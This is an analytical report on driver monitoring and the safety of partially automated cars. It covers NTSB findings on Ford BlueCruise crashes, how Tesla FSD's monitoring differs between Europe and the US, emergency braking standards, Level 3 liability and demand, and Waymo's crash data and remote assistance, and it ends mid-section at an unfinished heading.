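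These gaps also affect the regulator, because carmakers can only report the crashes they know about. From July 2021, when NHTSA's reporting rule took effect, to the end of 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker reported more than 99, and nine reported fewer than ten each.

Tesla finds out about far more crashes, though its cars may also crash more often with automation on, or their owners may use it more. Data sent by the car alerted Tesla to 83% of the incidents it reported. Such data alerted Ford to at most two of its 35, and one of those two involved a truck Ford was using to test a system still in development. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses many crashes.

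The rule also discourages carmakers from detecting crashes, because a carmaker that gets better at it has more crashes to report and looks more dangerous than its competitors. This disadvantage would disappear if NHTSA required all new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer has to report, as the NTSB now recommends.

The board also wants these cars to record when the automation was available and switched on, what alerts the driver received, and any faults in the system. In December 2024, NHTSA revised the US rule on crash recorders to cover 20 seconds before a crash instead of five, but the rule still requires no data about automation. The European Union requires recorders to store the status of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. This requirement has applied to new models of passenger car since July 2022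 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024.

The board first asked for such data in 2017, after the Williston crash, so American regulators have had years to act. NHTSA planned to begin work on a rule but dropped the plan in 2025. In 2026 the board closed its old recommendations, judging the response to them unacceptable, and replaced them. In 2017 it had also asked carmakers to report how many miles their cars drive with automation on. Its two new recommendations on crash data leave out mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

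Better crash data would give carmakers only part of the feedback they need. A factory learns from false alarms and from faults that an operator catches in time, whereas crash reports cover only the faults that drivers failed to catch. Carmakers would also need to study takeovers, which drivers make for many reasons besides danger. Even if a carmaker learned from every takeover, the lessons would protect only people who drive after the next update.

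## Which safeguards in the car keep a lapse of attention from becoming a crash?

A driver who looks away depends on the safeguards already in the car. The car may detect the lapse and alert the driver. It may block the automation on some roads or above some speeds, which leaves more room for a slow reaction. If the driver still does nothing, the car may brake by itself.

### What the car can measure

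A driver monitoring system has to infer attention from what its sensors can detect. The older method measures the torque the driver's hands apply to the wheel. Darkness and sunglasses don't affect it, but it can't detect where the driver is looking. A driver can hold the wheel firmly while reading a message, and a driver who watches the road with a light grip may get an unnecessary warning.

A camera aimed at the driver's face measures attention more directly than a torque sensor on the steering wheel. Software estimates where the head and eyes point and assigns the driver's gaze to a zone. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, the zones include the windshield, side windows, instrument panel, center screen and footwells, and only the windshield counts as attentive. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of camera and torque sensor better than torque sensing alone, but the system relies on the camera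 once the driver lets go of the wheel in hands-free driving.

Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature detects drowsiness from irregular steering, so it does not work while the automation is steering, which is when a sleepy driver has the least to keep him awake.

### Two alert rules and one driver

The car also needs a rule for when to warn the driver. The table compares Ford's rule in the 2022 Mach-E with the one Euro NCAP, the European car-rating program, now applies to candidates for its top rating.

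| | Ford, 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Several short looks away | Not added up | Alert after 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the clock | 0.2 seconds in most cases | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver kept glancing between his screen and the road, and each glance at the road reset Ford's timer. The five-second record shows no look at the screen long enough to break Euro NCAP's three-second rule either. The cumulative rule is meant for this pattern, but whether it would have warned him depends on what he did before the recording began.

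The NTSB says the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It reached that total by adding the four seconds from the recording to the two longer glances away, of five or eight seconds each, that set off Ford's alerts. But the first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the glance that triggered it happened before the 30 seconds began. The evidence shows him looking away for about 10 to 13 of those 30 seconds. He may have looked away for longer, since nobody knows where he was looking for much of that time.

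If he never looked at the road for two full seconds after the first alert, his total would have reached 10 seconds no later than 8 seconds before impact, when Ford's second alert sounded anyway. The benefit would have come afterwards if the car had kept warning him until he looked up for two seconds, because the warning would still have been sounding during his last glances at the screen.

Suppose he had looked up for two seconds after the second alert. Euro NCAP's count would have restarted and could not have reached 10 again before the crash. But the stopped car was already in view, and two seconds might have been long enough for him to see that it wasn't moving.

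An earlier alert would probably have helped less than making the driver take a longer look at the road. Euro NCAP's three-second limit would have triggered the second alert at least two seconds earlier, when the Honda was about 330 meters away. But when Ford's alert came, the Honda was still about 270 meters away, more than twice the distance the driver needed to stop, and he went back to his screen.

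If the Philadelphia driver was looking at a phone in front of the windshield, a limit on how long drivers can look away from the road would not have caught her, because the software recorded her as watching the road. To catch this kind of distraction, the system has to recognize the phone.

### If the driver doesn't respond

The first of Ford's alerts depends on where the driver is looking. If he is looking at the instrument panel, the car shows a message there and adds a chime three seconds later. If he is looking anywhere else off the road, it gives both at once. If the driver doesn't respond to any of the alerts, the Mach-E slows to about 6 mph if it detects the lane lines and has no vehicle in front of it, or stops completely if it can't detect the lines.

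Slowing protects the people in the car from a high-speed crash into something ahead, but it leaves a slow or stationary car in a highway lane, much like the ones the two Fords hit. If the car has slowed to 6 mph, a driver coming up behind at 70 mph closes on it at 64 mph. Reaching the shoulder would be safer, if the car can change lanes safely unsupervised.

A lockout disables the automation for the rest of the trip or longer. It works partly as a penalty and partly by ending the use of automation that the driver has stopped supervising. But it also returns the steering to a driver just detected as inattentive. That is reasonable if the driver was reading messages, because he can put the phone down. If he is asleep, the car has to wake him or slow down before it returns control.

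### Missed lapses and false alarms

Any monitor can catch more lapses if its makers accept more false alarms. Suppose a driver is dangerously inattentive in 1% of half-minutes, and the monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 half-minutes, a little over eight hours, it gives 9 justified warnings and about 50 unjustified ones. A less sensitive version that catches 70% of lapses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest gives 7 justified warnings and about 10 unjustified ones. Its warnings are much more believable, but it misses three lapses in ten instead of one.

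Drivers complain about how monitoring systems handle clothing as well as about their thresholds. Tesla Mag's *FSD V15* reports that one of the most common complaints among users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is that the cabin camera loses track of their eyes under a cap or behind sunglasses. A Dutch owner quoted in The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) called the monitoring "strict, but supple", and mentioned both picking up a phone and wearing a hat with a visor. A good monitor should warn drivers who pick up a phone and still work when they wear a hat.

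Since a missed lapse can kill someone and a false alarm usually only annoys the driver, it makes sense to accept many false alarms for each lapse caught, but not so many that drivers stop believing the warnings. Carmakers also worry that annoyed drivers will switch the system off. Losing automatic emergency braking would be serious, but losing partial automation would matter much less if IIHS is right that it adds little safety. False alarms do more harm when the car brakes in response to them.

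Better sensing can reduce both kinds of error. According to Tesla's release notes, FSD version 15, which reached the first American owners on November 21, 2026, extends camera monitoring to drivers wearing caps or sunglasses. If it works, these drivers will get fewer false alarms without gaining more freedom to look away. The same release also relaxes the monitoring rules when the driver chooses one of the faster driving styles, which gives the most freedom to drivers whose cars travel farthest during a lapse.

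### Did Tesla's recall change what drivers do?

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million American cars after NHTSA found that drivers did not always pay enough attention while Autopilot was steering (Reuters, *Dutch vehicle authority RDW says no Tesla recall planned in Europe*, 2023). Tesla's remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, planned no recall and said that European cars already differed in how they monitored drivers and warned those who misused the system.

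In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update was enough, citing crashes in cars that had already received it. It also noted that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse.

Crashes after a recall don't prove that the recall failed, since it might have prevented others, and a single case can settle little. In October 2026, for example, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a freeway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If it was, it is unclear why the monitoring had not woken him or stopped the car.

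Warnings taught the new Tesla drivers whom Mueller and colleagues followed to satisfy the reminders, but not to watch the road more. Lockouts evidently deter some drivers but not others. One driver in that study got most of the lockouts, and George McGee turned Autopilot back on after his. Some drivers also deliberately defeat the monitoring, so a carmaker can't assume that a driver who gets no warnings is paying attention.

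A fair test of whether an update helped would compare where drivers look under the old and new versions, using the same measure for both. Warning counts would not show this, because they change whenever the rule for issuing warnings does. The test would also have to follow drivers for at least a month, since they need time to learn how much the new version allows.

### Stricter in Europe, more lenient in America

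Tesla now sells much the same driver assistance system, FSD, under different monitoring rules on two continents. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it for Dutch roads in April 2026. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems "owing to the continuous and strict monitoring of the driver". By then, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometers with no incidents that RDW considers relevant.

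That record is encouraging, but the notice does not define what counts as a relevant incident, and no group of cars had the same software with weaker monitoring. The record therefore can't show that the monitoring was responsible. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, disputes the reasoning behind the approval. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that the more capable a system seems, the less well people supervise it, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not remove it.

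RDW has since approved further restrictions, starting with speed. Drivers could previously let the system exceed the speed limit it recognized by up to 50%, which allowed 150 km/h on a 100 km/h road. The maximum is now 10%, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

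A second set of restrictions, approved on November 16, 2026, deals with attention. IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* reports that the car will warn an inattentive driver sooner. If it detects inattention during a maneuver, it will immediately record a full strike. Above 130 km/h, the driver must hold the wheel. The strike rule is sensible because a lane change leaves less time to correct a mistake than steady driving.

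American rules have moved the other way. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that Tesla drivers there have been able to keep their hands off the wheel at any speed since the company switched to camera monitoring in 2024. In December 2025 Elon Musk said that FSD would allow texting depending on the surrounding traffic, although texting while driving is illegal in 49 states. In a later test by the enthusiast site Teslarati, described in *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.2.1 texting and driving*, the tester looked at his phone for about five seconds at a time in light and moderate traffic and got no alert.

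One informal drive is weak evidence about the software as a whole. But a carmaker that relaxes the alerts in light traffic is assuming that such traffic is safe, and the San Antonio driver hit a stopped car in those conditions. Relaxing the alerts also gives drivers a more persuasive reason than the manual does to think the carmaker expects them to look away.

### Limits on roads and speed

Restrictions on where the automation works don't depend on detecting a lapse. Ford uses geofencing to confine hands-free driving to mapped highways. A similar limit would have kept Autopilot off at Delray Beach and in Key Largo. The NTSB favors geofencing because it doesn't leave compliance to the driver.

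Both BlueCruise crashes happened on roads Ford had approved, so geofencing leaves much of the problem unsolved. It may concentrate the automation on the easy roads where drivers relax most. Ford also applies geofencing only to hands-free driving, while the hands-required mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph. The board calls that speed "clearly excessive" because it is far above what emergency braking can be expected to handle.

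Lower speeds help even a driver who is slow to react. The table shows this for the Philadelphia crash at the posted limit, at the highest speed Ford's speed-following cruise control would have allowed, and at the Ford's actual speed. The assumptions are that a stopped car comes into view 160 meters ahead, the shortest sight distance the road itself allowed there, and that the driver brakes at 7 meters per second squared.

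| Speed | Driver brakes after 1.5 s | Driver brakes after 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | Stops in 59 m | Stops in 99 m |
| 65 mph | Stops in 104 m | Hits the car at about 12 mph |
| 72.4 mph | Stops in 123 m | Hits the car at about 44 mph |

The board said that letting drivers set the cruise control 20 mph over the limit would have cancelled its safety benefit. That is nearly true for a driver who never brakes, as in Philadelphia, but for one who brakes two seconds late, the table shows a large difference between 65 and 72.4 mph and an even larger margin at 45 mph.

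Work zones need stricter settings because lanes are narrower and people may be standing in the road. BlueCruise made no such adjustment. Ford's map listed the limit in Philadelphia as 55 mph, but signs showing 45 were clearly visible. The speed-following cruise control gives the camera priority over the map, so the car could probably have identified the correct limit if that feature had been on. The board suggests that a system could reduce its speed tolerance or give alerts sooner in work zones.

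A map can't cover every case. Police in Fairfield had closed the freeway because of a crash earlier that night, so a car would have had to recognize the cones and flares itself.

### Braking without the driver

Ford lets drivers turn off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, although the braking comes back on at the next start. The NTSB wants Ford to require it to be on whenever BlueCruise is running. That would close an unnecessary gap, but it would not have changed either crash, because neither Ford driver had turned the braking off. To help in crashes like these, automatic emergency braking has to work at higher speeds.

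A new US standard, not yet in force, will require cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from speeds of up to 62 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet away to do this, even if it brakes as hard as a dry road allows. A car travelling at 74 mph that started braking at the same point would still hit the vehicle, but at about 39 mph. A study the NTSB cites puts the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

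Based on those figures, better braking is the most promising safeguard against a crash like the one in San Antonio. It would help whether the driver was distracted, drunk or asleep. But the calculation assumes that the car recognizes the obstacle in time, and neither Ford did.

Tesla has gone further by letting the car steer to avoid a crash. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) describes a feature, released that September, that can switch FSD on when a frontal crash is imminent and braking alone may not prevent it. It works only on highways, at speeds below 85 mph, when the road isn't slippery and the car detects no pedestrians or cyclists. The car can also take over if the driver seems inattentive, for example while reaching into the back seat.

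During such a maneuver the accelerator has no effect and light braking doesn't cancel it, so a driver has to turn the wheel firmly to override it. That prevents a startled driver from undoing a good maneuver, but makes a wrong one harder to stop. So far the public evidence for the feature is mostly owners' videos, which show that it can work but not how often it does, or how often it acts unnecessarily.

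### Sharing the steering

Monitoring is meant to restore a driver's attention after it lapses, but the design of the steering may make a lapse less likely. With cooperative steering, the driver can move the car within its lane while the automation keeps helping. In other systems, even slight steering by the driver stops the lane centering. A Tesla driver must then switch it back on, while GM's Super Cruise resumes by itself, sometimes after a delay, once the driver has centered the car and stopped steering.

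IIHS tested whether this matters in its November 2024 survey by showing 1,260 owners videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their own make, with the automation on. One showed a clear road. In another, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane.

| Owners with cooperative steering, compared with the others | Clear road | Steady trailer | Weaving trailer |
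|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Would keep their hands off the wheel | About the same | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

Each group included one system that allows hands-free driving and one that requires hands on the wheel, so that distinction alone doesn't explain the difference between the groups. Most owners believed their own system was cooperative even when it wasn't, so any effect probably came from habit rather than knowledge.

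The survey showed people an alarming video and recorded what they said they would do, but a driver looking at a phone never gets to that decision. Owners of different makes may also differ in other ways. In the two BlueCruise crashes the steering was cooperative, but neither driver was steering. One wasn't touching the wheel and the other appeared to be resting her forearms on it.

A system that yields easily to the driver also holds the center of the lane less precisely. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that drivers can feel this imprecision and that it discourages them from relying on the system too much, but only if the system requires hands on the wheel. This is a milder version of the unreliable AI in Athey and colleagues' model, and it is far safer than introducing real errors because the car stays in its lane.

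### Warning the driver when the car can't see

A car can also monitor its own cameras. If it detects that glare or fog has degraded them, it can alert the driver to take over instead of failing without warning. In October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's FSD does this in time.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis will assess whether FSD can detect reduced visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). It covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian.

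According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA found that FSD failed to detect poor visibility or alerted drivers only just before impact. In several crashes, it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has updated the software, but said the update would have affected only about a third of the nine crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). It has also asked the company to explain Musk's post about texting.

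Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are weak evidence of how often the detection fails, especially since Tesla told the agency that limits in its data may have led it to undercount the crashes. But they do show that a late alert helps little. Drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed took 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and a car at 70 mph travels about 85 meters in that time.

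Earlier warnings have a drawback here too. If the car handed over control every time the sun was low, drivers would get many unnecessary takeovers and might stop taking them seriously. The car could instead slow down as soon as its view got worse and ask the driver to take over only if the problem continued. Slowing down would give both the car and the driver more time.

### Who sets the rules?

Europe has binding rules for driver monitoring, while the United States relies mostly on ratings and recalls.

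| Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | Compulsory on new models since 2024 and on all new cars since July 2026 | A system that tracks gaze and warns, in manual driving as well |
| UN Regulation 171 | Approval rule for driver assistance in Europe | Measures against overreliance, with warnings by sight, sound and touch |
| Euro NCAP | Voluntary, but necessary for a top rating | Limits on long and accumulated looks away, and phone detection |
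| IIHS ratings | Voluntary, since 2024 | Accurate tracking, phone detection and resistance to trickery |
| China's draft standard | Proposed in 2025 | Checks on both the driver's hands and gaze |
| NTSB recommendations | Advice, issued in 2026 | Warnings for accumulated glances, phone detection and better-timed alerts |

The EU warning is the broadest, because it applies whether or not the car has partial automation. Regulation 171 covers the automation itself. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements under this regulation and on the exemptions it needed. These were necessary because FSD does things the ordinary rules don't yet allow. The Finnish agency Traficom says Europe can already approve hands-free systems for motorways, but other systems must require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

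EU member states could vote in December 2026 on accepting the Dutch approval EU-wide. Amendments to Regulation 171 are also coming. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects to hands-off systems that start maneuvers by themselves and says FSD appears to go beyond even the amended rules.

The NTSB can't impose rules, but in letters dated April 14, 2026, it asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 automation, and Ford to improve its own monitoring system (NTSB, 2026). It also asked the Transportation Department for guidelines on maximum speeds, designs that keep drivers engaged, and which safety systems must be on whenever the automation is. It repeated an older request that new cars be able to detect an impaired driver, which bears directly on the Philadelphia crash. It asked for replies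 within 90 days.

The board had already asked NHTSA and SAE International in 2020 to develop a performance standard for driver monitoring together. In 2025, NHTSA told the board that SAE had shown little interest, but that the agency had enough expertise to write a standard alone. Meanwhile, Americans who want to know how long a new car will let its driver look away must rely on ratings from IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports, which have sometimes disagreed about the same car.

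## Can the work be divided so that nobody has to watch a machine that drives?

Level 2 automation makes drivers watch a machine that rarely needs help, so carmakers need cameras and alerts to keep drivers attentive. Nobody would have to watch a machine drive if the human drove while the machine watched, if the machine drove and alerted the human several seconds before it needed help, or if the machine drove alone.

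| Arrangement | Who notices the unusual case | Time the human has | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human watches (Level 2) | The human, if the sensors miss it | Often a few seconds | Mostly the driver |
| Human drives, machine intervenes | The human, with the machine as backup | As long as in ordinary driving | Mostly the driver |
| Machine drives, human on call (Level 3) | The machine | Usually at least ten seconds | Varies by country |
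| Machine drives alone (Level 4) | The machine | Nobody has to respond | Mostly the company behind the car |

### The human drives and the machine steps in

Automatic emergency braking is the simplest way to reverse the roles. The car's sensors measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and the software calculates how soon the two would collide. If the gap is 40 meters and closing at 20 meters per second, they would collide in two seconds. If the driver doesn't brake in time, the car warns him and then brakes by itself. Fitts and his co-authors recommended in 1951 that machines should monitor people, which is how this system divides the work.

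The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger than the evidence for partial automation. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million cars with police reports from 16 states. It compares how often cars with and without the feature ran into the vehicle ahead, using another type of crash to adjust for exposure to traffic. Cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and 55% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. The reduction in all front-to-rear crashes grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

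Emergency braking had a smaller effect on fatal and serious-injury crashes, perhaps because they more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers. It reduced them by 42%. Pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 8.5%. The records show whether a car was built with these systems but not whether they were switched on, so the systems may prevent somewhat more crashes when on than these figures suggest.

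The figures come from ordinary driving, so they already include any front-to-rear crashes that happen because drivers pay less attention when they know the car can brake for them. The figures may not include any extra crashes of other kinds.

A driver who steers by hand can't look away for long before the car starts to leave its lane, which reminds him to look up. He also never has to wonder whether the car is about to act, because normally it isn't. When either the human or the machine drives and the other watches, a crash happens only if both fail. It still matters which one drives, because the machine can be equally good in both roles but the human can't. Suppose a driver misses 1% of hazards when driving by hand, the machine misses half in either role, and their failures are independent. Together they miss 0.5%. If they swap roles and the driver, who now only watches, misses 10%, together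 they miss 5%, ten times as many.

Toyota has tried to extend this idea to steering and acceleration. Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* describes a system called Guardian, which leaves the driver in control until he nears the limit of what the software calculates to be safe, then nudges him back. Pratt compared it to a fighter jet, where a computer translates the pilot's stick movements into commands that keep the plane stable. In a demonstration on a closed course, a car emerged from behind a row of parked vehicles too late for braking alone to prevent a collision, and Guardian steered around it and back into the lane.

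Toyota uses the name Chauffeur for the alternative, software that replaces the driver. In IEEE Spectrum's *Gill Pratt of Toyota*, Pratt argues that safety is no reason to build Chauffeur, since the same technology can be used in Guardian to protect people who drive themselves. This is a good argument if Guardian works as well on real roads as in the simulations and track tests Pratt presented, but his presentation didn't include crash rates.

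Having the human drive while the machine supervises creates a danger when the machine intervenes by mistake. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked for no obstacle, in some cases stopping completely in a travel lane. Truckers have also blamed shadows from overpasses for false braking. Even an attentive driver can do little about this if the vehicle overrides his controls.

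Automatic emergency braking also remains weak at high speed. The new US standard for braking from up to 62 mph was due to take effect in September 2029. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying it until September 2031 for major manufacturers, citing tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

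The driver also gets no rest. Emergency braking may save him from a crash three hours into a highway trip, but he has had to steer the whole way.

### The machine drives and calls the human

A Level 3 driver may read until the car signals him to take over. UN Regulation 157, the approval rule for such systems in Europe and several other countries, normally gives him at least ten seconds to respond, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. If he doesn't respond, it slows gently to a stop with its hazard lights on. If a collision is imminent, the car has to act by itself.

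Ten seconds is far longer than the 2.7 seconds drivers take on average in takeover experiments. But Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) cites a NHTSA study in which some participants took up to 17 seconds, so the car still needs the fallback.

The ten seconds help only with events the car can predict, such as the end of the approved road. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels 361 meters in that time. If a stopped vehicle comes into view 160 meters ahead, the car would reach it in 4.4 seconds, so it must avoid it without the driver's help. A Level 3 car therefore has to handle almost any sudden hazard that a driverless car would face on the same road. If its sensors miss the stopped vehicle, probably nobody will notice, because the driver may be reading.

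Level 3 removes the duty to watch the road, but the driver still has to stay awake through a long wait that occasionally ends in an urgent task. Staying awake was hard for the drivers in Vogelpohl's simulator study, who had the same duty.

### Who answers for a Level 3 car?

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with its equipment in control and nobody monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 system can't meet this definition, however well it drives.

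While an authorized system is on, the Act calls the person at the wheel a "user-in-charge" and generally protects him from prosecution for how the car drives. The company behind the system answers to the regulator. If the car signals him to take over, he loses this protection when the time allowed for the handover runs out. A separate law from 2018 makes the insurer compensate victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. The government planned to bring the full authorization scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

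German law leaves more responsibility with the driver. He may turn his attention away from traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car prompts him to, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can't continue. Having to notice such circumstances means he still has to watch a little. The car's keeper is liable to victims even without fault, up to a total of €10 million for deaths and injuries caused by automated driving, twice the usual limit. The keeper's insurer can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if the system was defective.

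The carmaker therefore does not necessarily pay for every Level 3 crash, but it becomes much harder to shift the blame to a driver who was reading a book, because he may have done nothing wrong.

### Why Level 3 cars disappeared from showrooms

BMW began offering its Level 3 system in the 7 Series in March 2024, for an extra €6,000. It worked on motorways with physically separated lanes at up to 60 km/h, so mostly in traffic jams. BMW dropped it from the updated car in 2026, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

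Mercedes had raised Drive Pilot's maximum speed to 95 km/h in Germany, but in January 2026 it paused the system too. Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, reports that this left American buyers with no Level 3 car. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with a supervised point-to-point system, with early access starting in some Californian cities in December 2026.

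TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026) reports that Ford and General Motors still aim to introduce Level 3 in 2028, while Stellantis has shelved its program. Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 in the Chinese city of Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Mercedes is developing a new version for speeds up to 81 mph, WardsAuto reports.

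The price explains much of the weak demand. Over four years, a driver who spent 15 minutes a day in suitable traffic jams, 220 days a year, would have paid BMW about €27 per hour of reading. Rain or roadworks could make the system unavailable and raise that figure. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) also says that the system's narrow limits and price hurt it, but adds that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem.

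A supervised system can cover more roads at higher speeds than a Level 3 system because the driver is supposed to catch what it misses. The carmaker saves on engineering and leaves most of the responsibility with the driver. The supervised system also feels more capable to customers, although only Level 3 lets them look away. If buyers and courts treat the driver's supervision as if it were reliable, carmakers have little reason to build a car that doesn't need supervision.

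### Google's test with its own employees

Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, tried supervised highway driving before most carmakers did, then abandoned it. In the fall of 2012, it lent its automated Lexus cars to employees outside the project for the freeway part of their commutes. The volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew cameras were filming them. Fortune (2016) reports that 140 employees took part.

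The test users liked the cars. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner because traffic no longer exhausted her. But the videos also showed a man searching the back seat for his laptop at 65 mph. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that others put on makeup or used their phones, and that at least one napped.

John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later said the team dropped this work a couple of days after seeing the footage of someone asleep, according to Trusted Reviews' *Here's the real reason why Google shelved its early self-driving car projects*. Business Insider reports that he said at the 2019 Frankfurt motor show that the system was so advanced that drivers became "too comfortable, too quickly".

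The story favors Waymo, which now sells driverless rides, and the company says it also wanted to serve people who can't drive. It has not reported how many volunteers behaved badly, or for how long. Still, these volunteers had more reason to behave than most owners do, because they had made a written promise and their employer was filming them in its own car.

### How safe are cars with no driver?

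Waymo instead developed cars that need nobody at the wheel. If the cars are safe enough, they are an example of what Athey and colleagues call replacement AI.

The largest peer-reviewed comparison available is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's own study of 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had.

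Independent research has also found fewer crashes with Waymo's cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted 64 crashes of the kind people report to the police, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% less common. With only 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true overall reduction anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. The results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

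Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). Deaths alone are still too rare for a precise comparison, because at the US average of about one per 80 million miles, human drivers would have had only three or four over that distance.

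These results don't apply directly to supervised highway driving, because Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways. The results also compare a maintained fleet of modern cars with all human drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car with emergency braking would be a tougher comparison. But the results show that a car can drive on many city streets with nobody watching it and still crash much less often than the average driver.

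### Does the watching return in a remote office?

Driverless taxis still have human support. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to the company's account of the agents' role. That is one agent for every 43 cars, far too few to watch them all closely. When a car asks for help, an agent can suggest a route, but the car still does the driving. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

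Having the car ask a remote agent for help avoids most of the vigilance problem, because the agent needs to pay attention only when a request arrives. The agent can still get the answer wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked whether the bus had active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were extended, according to the NTSB. No crash occurred, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

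Like an operator called to a control room in the middle of a fault, a remote agent has to understand the scene quickly, without having been in the traffic beforehand as a supervising driver has. But the car has usually stopped or can wait, so the agent can take a few more seconds to look than the driver could. The car could also send the question to two agents when a wrong answer might endanger a child.

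Remote agents can't help with a hazard that the car doesn't recognize or that develops too fast for them to respond. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, it had braked by itself from 17 mph. The remote agent then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB.

Some companies give remote staff a different job. Changing Lanes reports that Baidu and WeRide have remote operators who can drive the cars, and that Tesla's Austin service has used remote staff to monitor its fleet and intervene if cars get stuck. If those employees must spot dangers that the car has missed, they are doing the supervising driver's job from an office, with a video delay. Senator Markey's office, which investigated remote assistance at seven companies, argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter remote safeguards than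 one with a human backup inside. The safest staffing rule would be to let the car depend on a remote answer only when it can safely wait for one.

### Is supervised automation worth keeping in the meantime?

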